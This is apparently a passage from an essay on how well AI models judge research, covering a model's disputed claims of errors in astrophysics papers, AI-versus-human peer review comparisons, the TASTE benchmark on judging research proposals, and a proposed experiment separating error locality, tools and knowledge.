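
Opus 5.5 has also looked for errors in unaltered papers. A widely shared post in November 2026 said the model had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett examined the claim in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). The project had screened about 50,000 papers, but mostly for signs of problems such as plagiarism or chatbot-written text. The 872 objections came from detailed checks of 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

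Durrett asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the objections to papers he knew. In one, Opus 5.5 argued that the match a paper claimed between simulated and real galaxies depended on mixing different ways of calibrating the observations. Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. He added that Opus 5.5 had put too much weight on a single calibration, which researchers in the field generally avoid doing.

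Durrett concluded that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes. Torrey checked too few of the 872 objections to estimate an overall false alarm rate, and the ones checked weren't a random sample. But the example shows why a critic can score 96% on planted errors and still be difficult to use on real papers. Judging whether a match is good enough requires knowing how much weight specialists give each measurement, which is as demanding for people checking the objections as it is for the critic.

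Some studies avoid needing an answer key by asking which of two reviews is better. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The papers were real and had natural flaws, but a preference doesn't show how many flaws a review missed or invented.

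### Judging research proposals

All four properties are unfavourable when the task is choosing between research proposals. The only way to test a proposal is to do the research, and even then a failed project may have been worth trying. A proposal can be weak because of its overall idea even if every sentence in it is correct. Separate scores for importance and feasibility don't settle how to weigh one against the other. Judging a proposal also takes much of the same knowledge as writing one.

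*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two, and a model has to pick the same one. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

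Fable 5's score is only slightly better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. These gains suggest some real ability.

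Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but with so few pairs, that could be bad luck rather than a sign that the model's judgement is worse than guessing.

Some of the models' difficulty came from how the test presented the proposals. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models still focused on this, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on the 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of these 18.

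The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have made them hard for models to judge. Opus 4.6 generated and graded many candidates, and only the better ones remained. This would have removed many of the weaknesses that a model can recognise.

### When the experts disagree

At first, another researcher would confirm a researcher's preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement was then 68% among preferences held with strong confidence, and 77% in the final benchmark, which also required the scores to differ by at least two points.

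Disagreement between experts limits how well any judge could score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 87%, so a judge that always picked the better proposal would match one expert's choices only 87% of the time. If they agree 53% of the time, p is about 62%, so on the original, unfiltered preferences a perfect judge would score barely higher than Fable 5 does on TASTE.

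Experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief, so matching them isn't the same as being right. All ten experts came from two organisations and had between six months and four years of experience.

The recorded discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they valued or combined importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. These disagreements fit the idea that the task lacks ground truth, doesn't split neatly into parts and requires specialist knowledge. But in another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

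Each researcher had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal, which left little time to avoid such mistakes. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The 60% on proposals and the 96% on clinical trials measure different things, so the gap between them may not come from the task properties. A critic that guesses would find few of the planted errors, whereas a judge that guesses would get half of the pairs right. The tasks also differ in all four properties at once, and in their writers and the reliability of their answer keys, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

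### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Some of the evidence for the four properties avoids these problems. Chandak and colleagues tested the same graders with and without reference answers, and Deng and colleagues tested the same critics with and without a sandbox, so differences in difficulty or writer can't explain the improvements. The evidence on locality is weaker because the deeper tasks were also harder, even in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

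A better experiment would make the same error local or dispersed by rewriting the text around it, and vary the critic's tools and knowledge separately. Suppose an imaginary country requires two exits in any hall with more than 300 seats. A report describes a hall with 350 seats and one exit. The experimenters could vary three things:

- **Locality:** the number of seats and the number of exits appear either in the same paragraph or nine pages apart.
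- **Tools:** the critic either has a program that lists every mention of a subject in the report or has to rely on reading.
- **Knowledge:** the experimenters either teach the critic the rule beforehand or don't.

This gives eight combinations. Each also needs a sound version, in which the hall has two exits, to measure false alarms. The writer, the length of the report and the correction stay the same, so rewriting changes the evidence span without changing the underlying problem. An invented rule, like the invented facts Davidson and colleagues used, lets the experimenters control what the critic knows.

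The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Comparing distant passages is hard in itself | Critics that know the rule catch fewer dispersed errors, even with the search program |
| Critics fail to find the relevant passages | The search program removes most of the gap between local and dispersed errors |
| Critics lack the necessary knowledge | Teaching them the rule helps about equally with local and dispersed errors |
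| Only difficulty or the writer's strength matters | Moving the passages makes no difference |

Several of these could be partly true. The experimenters would need about 360 flawed reports of each kind, 720 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60%. Testing whether the search program narrows the gap by 10 percentage points would take about four times as many. They would need fewer if they used the same errors in every combination.

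This design still uses planted errors. The experimenters could instead start with natural errors that people have confirmed, then move the relevant passages closer together or further apart. They could also repeat the experiment with reports by weak and strong writers. If locality mattered only because strong writers make more dispersed errors, critics would catch local and dispersed errors equally often within each writer's reports.

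*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) varies one of these factors, access to tools. Ten models judged how innovative papers in six disciplines were. They generally did better with tools for looking up publication data than with no tools or an ordinary web search, but GPT-5.6 Sol did badly when it had only these tools. The benchmark's correct answers come from an index based partly on publication data, so the tools may have supplied information close to the answer. The models judged whole papers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether tools help more with local or dispersed errors.
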